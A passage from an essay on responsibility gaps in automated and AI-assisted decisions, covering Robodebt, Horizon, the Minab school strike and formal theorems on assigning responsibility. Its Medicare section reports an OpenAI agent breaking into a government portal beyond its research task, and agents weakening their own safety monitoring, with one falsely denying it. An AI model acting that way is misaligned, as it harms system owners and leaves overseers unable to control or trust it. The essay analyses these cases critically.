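Morrison said in his defence that he had relied on his department's advice, and two official bodies disagreed about whether that was enough. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* quotes the royal commission's finding that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which later investigated him and five others, cleared him of corrupt conduct. Its deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, did not accept that he should have realised the proposal was misleading. *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026) quotes her blaming the departments for failing to tell ministers that the law had to change.

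The two bodies disagreed about what Morrison *should* have known, which is the harder half of the knowledge condition. He could easily have asked the department, but a minister who reads a great many proposals can reasonably expect officials to point out a legal problem. Whichever body was right, there is no responsibility gap here, because when one person keeps another ignorant, responsibility moves to the person who did so. If Morrison has an excuse, it is because officials failed to pass on what they knew, and those officials can answer for that.

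Officials could also plead ignorance, but Gordon de Brouwer, head of the Australian Public Service Commission, wrote that the excuse "but I wasn't told" simply "does not cut it". He also objected to coded messages, such as "we need to discuss", that let people later deny they knew. His commission found that 12 people had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times in total. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* also reports two findings of serious corrupt conduct.

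| Who | Official finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Kathryn Campbell, former head of Human Services | 12 breaches of the code; no corrupt conduct | No sanction, because she had left; for five years she must disclose the breaches if asked when seeking public service work |
| Renée Leon, her successor | 13 breaches of the code | The same |
| Ten current and former officials whom the commission did not name | 72 breaches of the code | Recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for the four still employed, one of whom retired first; for the others, the same duty to disclose |
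| Mark Withnell, Human Services | Serious corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015 | No referral for prosecution |
| Serena Wilson, former deputy secretary of Social Services | Serious corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 | No referral for prosecution |
| Scott Morrison | Faulted by the royal commission; no corrupt conduct, according to the anti-corruption commission | None |

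These consequences were light partly for legal reasons. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence, and a criminal court could not hear key admissions from its investigation. An inquiry that gets people to explain themselves may have to give up the chance to punish them for what they reveal. Some former officials also argued that the Public Service Commissioner had no power to investigate department heads who had left. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended making that power explicit, and parliament did so in August 2024, but former officials are still hard to discipline.

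The state paid far more than any individual did. In 2020 it promised to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another $1.751 billion in debts. In 2022 it distributed about $112 million in compensation, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million. Garbutt-Young's article *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of $3,800 each. Those who want an individual assessment will wait longest. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of their payments, more than eight years after the government stopped relying on averages alone.

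The budget measure was supposed to save $1.7 billion, but Garbutt-Young puts its total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Taxpayers, including the people who received false debts, bear that cost. Jonathan Beach, the judge who approved the settlement, criticised officials who were "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions. In March 2026, after the corruption findings, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek announced in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that the investigations were complete.

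Robodebt is a clear case of people evading responsibility where there was no responsibility gap. The system did what its designers intended, and the government could stop it with an announcement, as it eventually did in November 2019. The royal commission's remedies for automation are correspondingly modest. It recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to challenge them, and let independent experts examine the rules. An expert shown the averaging rule would have found the mistake within minutes.

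### Horizon and the subpostmasters

The British Post Office went further and prosecuted people based on computer records. From 1999 its branches kept their accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office expected them to replace any missing money. But faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing when it was not. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters of stealing between 1999 and 2015, as Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* recounts. Many more used their savings to cover losses that had never happened. Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

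The government-owned Post Office chose to use Horizon, demanded the money, and brought most of the prosecutions itself. Fujitsu also had some control, because its staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In a clear example of a moral crumple zone, subpostmasters who could not inspect or correct the system went to prison for its errors.

Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate, and subpostmasters who rang for help were often told that nobody else was having problems. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, so a defendant had to find a fault in a system whose technical records belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu.

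This excuse, that the system was too reliable to have caused the shortfalls, is almost the opposite of the one Matthias offers for learning machines, that they are unpredictable. An organisation might use both, calling a system reliable when accusing other people and unpredictable when the organisation itself is accused. If the system really was unpredictable, the organisation should not have vouched for it.

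Horizon was harder to abandon than Robodebt. The Post Office was still running its branches on Horizon in 2025, long after the faults were widely known, because it had no replacement ready. That would have been a fair reason to keep Horizon in the branches, but not to keep using its figures in court, since the branches could operate without prosecutions. A controller may depend on a system for a critical function and still be free to stop using the system's output for other purposes.

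In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more in 2024. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, lost her CBE that year. Police have opened a criminal investigation but warned that trials may not begin until 2028.

Compensation has been slow too. The 555 subpostmasters who sued the Post Office settled in 2019 for about £58 million, most of which went on legal costs and repaying the investors who had funded the case. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) argues that the claims process has since been slow and adversarial, largely because of the Post Office's own approach and not just its lawyers. By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion to over 7,300 people. A year later, a committee of MPs was still pressing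 ministers to clear the remaining claims in one of the compensation schemes by the end of 2026.

The same committee urged Fujitsu, the system's developer, to make an interim payment immediately. The company had accepted in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute, but the public has paid the bill. On 1 December 2026, a headline in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* still described Fujitsu's contribution as coming "very soon".

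The count of victims is also still incomplete. The Department for Work and Pensions, with support from the Post Office, also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefits fraud. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes the slow progress of the department's reviews. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) includes a useful public dashboard that tracks the inquiry's recommendations, but it cannot make departments act faster.

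### The agent and the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI AI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, often by using other software. OpenAI had asked this one to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

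Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the best account of who knew what, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI told the Australians it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information, or deleted any data.

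Services Australia, which runs Medicare, also ran Robodebt under an earlier name. It was not the controller this time, because it had not bought the agent or agreed to its use and could not withdraw it. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it held all the authority over the agent. The problem of many hands may still arise inside OpenAI, but people in Australia know which company to ask.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company then took 29 days to email Services Australia. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it.

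OpenAI may have an excuse for much of the first part of the delay, since nobody can read billions of records as they come in. It had no such excuse for the following month, when it knew what had happened and whose portal it was. Its staff may have been checking the facts or working through a long list of similar incidents, but OpenAI can be asked to explain why it waited. The government was responsible for the last part of the delay.

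OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI did disclose that one of its models had got in, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Still, the email was the kind an outsider might send after noticing a flaw, even though OpenAI's own agent had already been inside the system.

The Australian government made the breach public in late September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He described the break-in in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed. The agent may also have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare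 "unacceptable"*). Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in November.

So far, criticism is the only consequence on the public record. The Australian government set up a taskforce and plans an AI safety law for 2027, and the European Commission reportedly intends to investigate OpenAI. But no official body has yet announced that it found the company or anyone in it at fault.

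Even the documents came from the Australian government rather than OpenAI. A senator asked for them, and a minister supplied what the government held. Parliament could therefore question its own officials about why they took nine days to pass on an email, but the month in which OpenAI knew and said nothing remains largely unexplained.

There were other cases like the Medicare breach. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Few companies volunteer so much about their own failures, and outsiders would know much less without these disclosures. But this was not accountability in Bovens's sense, because OpenAI searched its own records and decided what to publish and when, and no outside body could check whether it had left any cases out.

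Four days later, OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). The company was willing to explain its agents' behavior but could not. That is much closer to the situation that worried Matthias than Robodebt was, since Robodebt's officials chose not to explain a system they could have described in a sentence.

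### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in total and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

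American forces were using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that uses AI to help select targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Newsweek reported that the system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long people had to check each target, because many people work in parallel and may have prepared some strikes beforehand. But a military that strikes faster must either use more people to check its targets or check them less.

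Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon review, based on officials involved in it. The officials listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The title overstates AI's role, since AI is only one of the four causes and a person chose to cut the staff. Newsweek also mentions ignored warnings. As early as March, Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. If the danger was familiar, it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

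Everyone who may have had a part in the strike has deflected responsibility. President Trump publicly blamed Iran. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

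Palantir's statement could be true even if the military relied on Maven too much. Software can work as intended and still produce a terrible recommendation from an old photograph. Whether the software is at fault depends on whether it should have warned its users about the photograph's age, which a general denial does not settle.

Armies do not normally show their suppliers how they choose targets, so Amodei's ignorance is less surprising than it sounds. But it means a developer may be unable to say what its product did in the case where people most want to know. Only the military, which has the records, can then explain the strike.

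"A human made the final decision" is also less informative than it seems. It rules out a fully autonomous weapon, but it doesn't identify the person or establish whether they saw a recent image of the building and had time to look for another. An officer who had good information and enough time but still approved the strike bears a great deal of responsibility. If the officer had only seconds to approve a recommendation based on old pictures, they are in much the same position as the operator in the power case, and the people who designed that process bear more responsibility.

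The Pentagon, which could settle most of this, opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that a related intelligence review had been delayed. As of 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, according to Newsweek. No US official body has publicly named anyone as responsible, and there is no public record of anyone being punished.

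The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported in September that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had nevertheless tightened its procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence, although the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike. Using AI to look for outdated images is sensible, and it might have saved the school. But if overreliance on AI was part of the problem, someone also has to check the AI's verification. The families of the dead still don't have the explanation that Sparrow thinks they are owed, though nothing about Maven makes it impossible to give them one.

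### Which of these is a gap?

There was no responsibility gap in Robodebt or Horizon. Identifiable people had control and knew the facts, or would have known them if they had asked. It took years to establish this because they or their colleagues withheld those facts. The two governments have paid out enormous sums, but most of the people who made the decisions have lost only their reputations.

The public evidence does not settle whether there was a responsibility gap at Minab. If the press accounts are right, there was none, because people chose the pace of the strikes, cut the staff and ignored the warnings. One can also imagine an innocent explanation, in which each officer reasonably trusted the one before and no one could have known that the pictures were out of date. The Pentagon's findings might support that explanation, but the Pentagon makes it harder to believe by keeping them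 secret.

The Medicare break-in comes closest to a real responsibility gap. Nobody told the agent to break in, nobody seems to have been watching, and even its developer struggles to explain some of what its agents do. For a few hours that morning, perhaps no one had the kind of control over it needed to be blamed for the break-in itself. But OpenAI chose to run an agent without the usual safeguards and let it reach other people's computers. Anyone who foresaw that such an agent might enter a system it had no right to access would have thought to restrict where it could go. OpenAI is therefore at least answerable for the breach. Whether it is also to blame depends on what it knew about its agents by 19 June and what precautions it took, and it has not published enough to settle that. After it found the other incidents, it could no longer treat another of the same kind as a surprise.

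None of the four is a confirmed gap, but four cases are a poor sample. Robodebt and Horizon became famous because investigators eventually found people to blame. If an inquiry into a death like those in the innocent version of the power case found that everyone had been careful, it would probably call the death an accident, and few people would hear of it again.

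## Mathematical results on when responsibility can be assigned

Some mathematicians and computer scientists study whether a group's decision procedure could ever produce a result that nobody is responsible for. They write down how the group makes a decision, including who acts when and what each member can do. An organisation that finds this flaw in its procedure can fix it before it hurts anyone, whereas an inquiry such as the Robodebt royal commission starts from a harm and works backwards through the documents.

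### Decisions as trees

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) models a decision as a tree. At each fork, one or more agents act, each of them a person or a machine, and every path ends in "yes" or "no". An agent has *counterfactual responsibility* for the result if, at some fork on the path taken, it had a strategy that would have guaranteed the opposite result whatever everyone else did. With this definition, one can calculate whether an agent meets the control condition by working backwards from the ends of the tree to find every fork from which that agent could force the opposite result.

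One example is the rule for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The president must authorise the launch, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are twelve feet apart, so nobody can turn both. If the missiles launch, the president and both officers are responsible, because any of them could have prevented the launch.

Now suppose the country is under nuclear attack and the president refuses to strike back. The president is not counterfactually responsible for the failure to launch, because an officer might not have turned a key even if ordered to launch. The officers are not responsible either, because they never had a decision to make. Nobody is responsible, which Naumov and Tao call a responsibility gap. Unlike the ordinary use of the term, theirs does not require that anyone ought to answer for the result, so "formal gap" is a safer name.

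### Someone who can settle it

In another example, a university dean can approve a proposal, reject it, or pass it to a committee of three that votes by paper ballot. No committee member can guarantee either result, so under this definition none of them is responsible for it. The dean is responsible however the committee votes, because the dean could have decided the opposite.

The dean can settle the question either way, so Naumov and Tao call the dean a "dictator". They call a procedure an *elected dictatorship* if every path through it contains a point at which some agent can settle the result. The term doesn't require an actual election, and different agents may have this power on different paths. Their main theorem is that if everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure has no formal gap exactly when it is an elected dictatorship.

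Half of the proof is easy. If an agent on the path could have guaranteed either result, it could have guaranteed the one that did not occur.

For the other half, suppose a procedure has no formal gap but contains a path on which nobody can ever settle the result. Someone is responsible at the end of that path, so somewhere along it someone could guarantee one of the two results. Suppose Ann can guarantee "yes" at the first fork where this happens. She cannot also guarantee "no", because nobody on this path can settle the result. The decision can therefore continue so that Ann can always guarantee "yes" but never "no", and it will end in "yes".

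Anyone responsible for that "yes" must have been able to guarantee "no" at some point. Nobody could guarantee any result before Ann's fork. Afterwards, Ann could not guarantee "no", and neither could anyone else, since two people can never guarantee opposite results at the same time. So nobody is responsible for this "yes", which contradicts the assumption that there was no gap.

The theorem covers only yes-or-no decisions. With three possible results, one agent may be able to block any one of them without being able to choose any, in which case there is neither a gap nor a dictator. A power shortage involves many power lines, but the theorem still applies if the question is only whether a particular hospital loses power.

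A more important limit is that the theorem requires someone to be responsible whichever result occurs, though often only one result is harmful. Under the two-key rule, three people are always responsible for a launch, even though there may be nobody responsible when no launch occurs. If someone must be responsible only for a launch, a veto is enough and the procedure needs no dictator. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study procedures in which only some results are unacceptable and note that many non-trivial ones avoid gaps.

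Clemency is an example of a procedure with a responsibility gap. In many American states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. Suppose the board refuses and the prisoner later proves to have been innocent. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused. The governor could not have overruled the board. So neither is counterfactually responsible for the execution.

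The missile rule requires several people to agree before they do harm, and the clemency rule requires several people to agree before they prevent it. A utility can adopt either kind of rule. If two managers must sign before the system may disconnect a hospital, both are responsible when it does. If two managers must sign to protect a hospital from disconnection, there may be nobody responsible for the disconnection when the first manager refuses.

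### Too many people to blame

Having several responsible people creates a different problem, because each can blame the others. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, use the American veto as an example. Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The president could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure.

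Naumov and Tao prove that if agents act one after another and see all the earlier moves, a procedure can avoid such *diffusion of responsibility* only if it is an elected dictatorship. With just two agents, this means one of them must be able to settle the result from the start. But responsibility can be diffuse even when one agent has this power, as Congress does over any bill, at least in this simplified model.

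The theorem does not apply to a majority vote by paper ballot, because people vote at the same time. Such a vote avoids diffusion of responsibility without a dictator, but with three or more voters this is because nobody is responsible.

Under these results, a utility can have exactly one person to blame only if it gives one person the power to settle the matter. But utilities usually require several approvals so that one person's mistake cannot cut off a hospital. For a critical social function, diffusion of responsibility is probably less bad than a gap, since patients' families would rather have two managers blaming each other than nobody to question.

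Finding responsibility gaps in a large organisation is also hard, because twenty people who each make one yes-or-no choice can produce more than a million paths. Jiang and Naumov prove that, when a procedure is described by a compact formula instead of a whole decision tree, checking it for gaps belongs to a class of problems for which computer scientists expect no generally efficient method. Checking for diffusion is also hard, though it belongs to a lower complexity class. A control room with four decision-makers is still small enough that a regulator could check it by hand.

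### The operator's button

In the power case, the system disconnects the hospital and the operator can override it. If the operator acts last and can see everything, the operator can determine the outcome, so formally there is no gap and the operator is responsible for the deaths. This makes the operator a moral crumple zone, because the result depends on the assumption that the operator knows what the override button will do and has time to press it.

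Naumov and Tao drop the first assumption in an example about drawing straws. Alice holds a long straw and a short one, hiding which is which, and Bob picks one. If he loses, he could have won by picking the other straw, but he did not know which straw would win, and it would be absurd to hold him responsible. Naumov and Tao therefore count an agent as responsible only if the agent also *knew how* to prevent the result. In the simplest case, this means having one action that would prevent it in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. Bob had no such action, and Alice could not control which straw he took, so neither is responsible.

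A blind override puts the operator in Bob's position. Suppose a shortage forces the system to cut one of two lines, each feeding a hospital, and one hospital's backup generator has failed. Only the system has data on the generators. The operator's only control is a button that switches which line is cut. Either pressing it or leaving it alone will protect the patients, but the operator cannot tell which. The system cannot guarantee their safety either, because the operator might press the button, so nobody is responsible, even if the system counts as an agent.

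Without the override button, the system would have determined the result alone. That formally closes the gap, but only by making a machine responsible, and on the standard view machines cannot be responsible. Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that responsibility for artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers for now. A blind override makes it harder to assign responsibility this way, because the owner can point out that a human had the final say.

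The utility could solve the problem by showing the operator which generator has failed. It could also change the button so that pressing it reconnects both hospitals and cuts off an industrial estate instead. This would protect the patients in both situations without the operator needing to know anything about the generators. To be responsible in Naumov and Tao's sense, a person has to know which action prevents the harm but does not have to understand the system.

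The theorem is less exact when agents lack information. Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure has no gap if every path contains someone who knows how to bring about either result. They also prove that every procedure without a gap has someone on each path who knows how to bring about one result and has an action that would bring about the other, though they may not know which action it is. This weaker condition does not guarantee that there is no gap. For example, if Bob may concede instead of drawing a straw, he knows how to lose but not how to win, and still nobody is responsible if he draws the wrong straw. Likewise, having an operator whose only reliable option is to black out the whole region does not rule out a gap.

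Drawing the decision tree requires someone to identify the points at which people decide. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* warns that an AI agent may merge several of these points into one continuous sequence, so that the chance to intervene has passed before anyone sees the result. An operator who first learns of a power cut after patients have died had no decision point on the path to those deaths, even if intervening was part of the job.

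### Control without blame, and blame without control

A person can be counterfactually responsible for an outcome without being to blame for it. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry ran into the back of his car. By their definition, the uncle was responsible for the collision because he could have prevented it by driving on, while the lorry driver was not, because the lorry was too heavy to stop in time. Yet few people would blame the uncle for trying to obey a traffic light.

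The definition can also miss an obvious culprit. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of two factories on a river, each holding 20 kilograms of a pollutant. It takes 15 kilograms to kill the fish. Factory A decides first and dumps its waste. It is not counterfactually responsible for the dead fish, because factory B might have killed them later anyway. Factory B is not responsible either, because by then it could no longer save them. This leaves a formal responsibility gap, even though factory A clearly poisoned the river.

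Both oddities come from the principle behind the definition, that a person is responsible only if they could have done otherwise. Naumov and Tao quote the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1969 wording of this principle, but Frankfurt stated it to argue against it. Even its defenders usually treat it as one of several conditions for responsibility.

One remedy, proposed by Shi (2023) in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, is to add a second kind of responsibility, for "seeing to" a result. An agent has this responsibility if it could guarantee the result from the start, kept that power throughout, and removed the last chance of any other result. In this sense, Factory A saw to the death of the fish, and the clemency board saw to the execution when it refused to help the prisoner. Shi proves that when only two agents act in turn and the result was avoidable, at least one of them is responsible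 in one of the two senses.

Gaps can return with three agents. Shi gives the example of Barry Beach, whom a Montana court had convicted of murder. The state's parole board could block clemency, and in December 2014 legislators introduced a bill to let the governor decide alone. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then refused clemency, nobody would have been responsible in either sense for keeping Beach in prison. But the legislature would have been responsible for the gap, because by approving the bill it could have ensured that the governor would be responsible for the decision. In the end, the state's House of Representatives approved the bill, and the governor freed Beach in November 2015.

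Jiang and Naumov call this *second-order responsibility*. If a reviewer fails to read a conference paper, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody assigned the paper to a reviewer, the chair of the conference committee is responsible for that. If the chair was ill and nobody appointed a replacement, one has to look further up. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* agents each act once, in order, and see all earlier moves, this search finds someone responsible within *n* steps, as long as the harm was avoidable.

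In the power case, the search leads from the operator back to the utility's earlier decision to choose a button that swaps lines blindly when a better button was available. The theorem shows only that someone could have prevented the gap. It does not show that they should have foreseen it, because it assumes that everyone understands the whole tree.

The demand for a guarantee is also too strict. Suppose the operator knows that the system picks the safer line 99 times out of 100, but swaps the lines out of irritation. This raises the risk to the patients from 1% to 99%. If they die, most people would blame the operator, but the operator is not responsible under the formal definition, because leaving the button alone was not certain to save them. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, treat raising the chance of harm as a ground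 for responsibility in its own right. They measure how much each decision increases the risk and combine the amounts. However, they find that some minimum and maximum values for these amounts conflict even though they seem reasonable, and they recommend two measures instead of one.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) also quantifies individual responsibility and uses a separate notion of responsibility for coalitions. Quantifying responsibility raises the question of whether the individual amounts sum to a meaningful total.

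### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that the amounts sometimes cannot add up. They consider groups of people and AI systems that influence one another in a loop. In a version of the power case, the loop has three members. One AI system cuts lines, the operator responds, a second AI system uses the response to update its forecasts, and the first relies on those forecasts when it next cuts lines.

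Each AI system in the loop gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1. The score is how often the system acts outside what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. A system that scores about 0.9 on both has an autonomy score of about 0.8. The theorem uses the lowest autonomy score in the loop.

Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four axioms for dividing responsibility for a type of outcome:

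1. *Attributability*: only those who had a causal effect on the outcome get a share.
2. *Foreseeability Bound*: nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew at the time.
3. *Non-Vacuity*: at least one share is above some minimum.
4. *Completeness*: the shares add up to exactly 1.

According to the *Accountability Incompleteness Theorem*, no division of responsibility can satisfy all four axioms if the autonomy score is above 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of members in the smallest loop containing both people and AI systems. For a three-member loop, the threshold is about 0.67.

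The proof uses the fact that some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by the first axiom nobody else gets a share of responsibility for them. By a preliminary result, no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 minus the autonomy score. The second axiom limits each member's share to the same value, so the shares of all *n* members add up to at most *n* × (1 − autonomy). The fourth axiom requires the shares to add up to 1, which is impossible when the autonomy score is above the threshold because this maximum is then less than 1.

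With three members and an autonomy of 0.8, each member's share of responsibility is at most 0.2 and the total is at most 0.6, so at least 0.4 is assigned to nobody. The contradiction does not depend on the third axiom.

Tibebu and Shemtaga let AI systems take shares of responsibility, so even a successful division might disappoint the hospital patients' families. At an autonomy of 0.6, the three-member loop is safely below the threshold. But the operator's share can be at most 0.4, so the two machines must take at least 0.6 between them. On the standard view, most of the responsibility has then gone to things that cannot bear it.

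### Do the axioms make sense?

The second axiom gives strange results even without AI. Suppose someone puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. The shooter could foresee the death with a probability of one sixth, so the axiom limits the shooter's share of responsibility to one sixth. Nobody else was involved, so nobody is responsible for the other five sixths. If the axioms rule out holding this shooter fully responsible, the axioms' failure in a loop of AI systems proves little about AI.

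Tibebu and Shemtaga base the axiom partly on legal writing about proportional liability, which they describe as scaling liability to the probability that the defendant's action caused the harm. Once the gun has gone off, that probability is practically 1. The axiom instead uses the probability that harm would follow, as it looked beforehand. A low probability of harm can reduce blame when someone had a good reason to take a small risk, but it does not limit how much blame a person can deserve.

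The fourth axiom assumes that the total amount of responsibility is fixed, so a larger share for one person leaves less for the others. Kaiserman rejects this assumption in *Responsibility and the ‘Pie Fallacy’* (2021). He argues that how responsible someone is depends on their own relationship to the outcome, not on how responsible anyone else is. If two people together push a third off a cliff, neither is only half responsible for the murder. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the axiom by pointing to joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each defendant liable for the whole of a harm. But the shares of two fully liable defendants add up to 2, which contradicts the axiom's fixed total.

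The threshold also moves in an odd direction as the loop grows. The table applies their formula to loops with an autonomy of 0.8.

| Members in the loop | Threshold | Most that the shares can total | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 0 |

A utility could eliminate the missing 0.4 by passing every decision through two more people who can foresee the result no better than the others. This reverses the problem of many hands, in which involving more people makes responsibility harder to assign. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept this consequence and advise organisations that want more autonomous systems to avoid small loops.

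The first step of Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof is also questionable, because it leaves out the people who set up the loop. The theorem is about outcomes that, by definition, nobody outside the loop can affect. They try to prove that every loop has such outcomes by noting that an outsider's action does not change the equations describing how the members behave. But it can change the numbers that go into those equations. For example, a manager outside the loop can change which lines the system cuts by entering hospitals as an absolute priority. The proof leaves out this kind of influence, although their model allows one-way links into a loop.

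A modeller can still exclude the manager by treating the settings as fixed, but then the manager has no share of responsibility because of how the modeller drew the diagram. An article on AIhub warns that attributing a failure to the system's autonomy draws scrutiny away from human choices about training, permissions and deployment. Treating the settings as fixed has the same effect.

### Information is not probability

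The theorem also depends on the lemma that limits what each member can foresee. In the appendix, Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that a member of the loop can have only limited information about what an autonomous machine will do, and therefore about the outcome. They conclude that the probability the member can give to the outcome has the same limit. This does not follow, because anyone can predict a likely outcome without special information. A person who has no information about tomorrow's weather in the Sahara can still be confident that it will not rain.

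Suppose the loop cuts power to at least one seriously ill person at home on 95% of the nights when there is a shortage. The operator knows this record but nothing else about what the system will do tonight. Under the lemma, with an autonomy of 0.8, the operator can foresee the harm with a probability of at most 0.2, but the correct figure is 0.95. If all three members know the record, their shares could total as much as 2.85, and no responsibility need be left unassigned.

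In the appendix, just before the lemma, Tibebu and Shemtaga prove a similar limit for a single pair of agents. That proof starts with the outcome's ordinary probability and adds a term for any extra information. The proof for the loop leaves out the ordinary probability. If that probability is restored, a harm that happens often no longer produces a contradiction, however autonomous the machines are.

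Rare harms cause the opposite problem. If a hospital loses power on one shortage night in a thousand and nobody has any warning, each member can foresee it with a probability of about 0.001. Their shares then total at most 0.003, even if the machines do exactly what their supervisors want. Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that a satisfactory division always exists below the threshold is therefore also untrue. Their argument assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which is most of what they needed to prove.

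They also tested the theorem on 3,000 computer-generated groups and found no exceptions. But they calculated the missing responsibility from the theorem's own formula, so the test could hardly have found any. They acknowledge that it shows only that the model is internally consistent.

Without the lemma, all that remains is the claim that if people's shares of responsibility cannot exceed their foresight, and nobody foresaw much, the shares will not add up to 1. This restates Matthias's argument in numbers. It gives no independent reason to accept that foresight limits responsibility in this way, and the revolver case is a good reason to think it does not.

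Tibebu and Shemtaga also state that additional oversight, transparency and audits cannot solve the problem "at a fixed autonomy level". That qualification matters because their autonomy score falls when supervisors learn more about a system's beliefs, and they accept that enough transparency could bring a system below the threshold. So even on their terms, a utility could make progress by showing its operators the information the system has. This would also keep the operators out of Bob's position with the two straws.

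## Tracing responsibility back to those who build and deploy the system

Jiang and Naumov search back from the operator to whoever chose the blind override button, and find someone who could have prevented the harm. Whether that person is to blame depends on what they could have known, and what else they could have done, when they chose it. Philosophers call this kind of inquiry tracing, which bases responsibility for a harm on an earlier choice that someone made while they still had control and knowledge.

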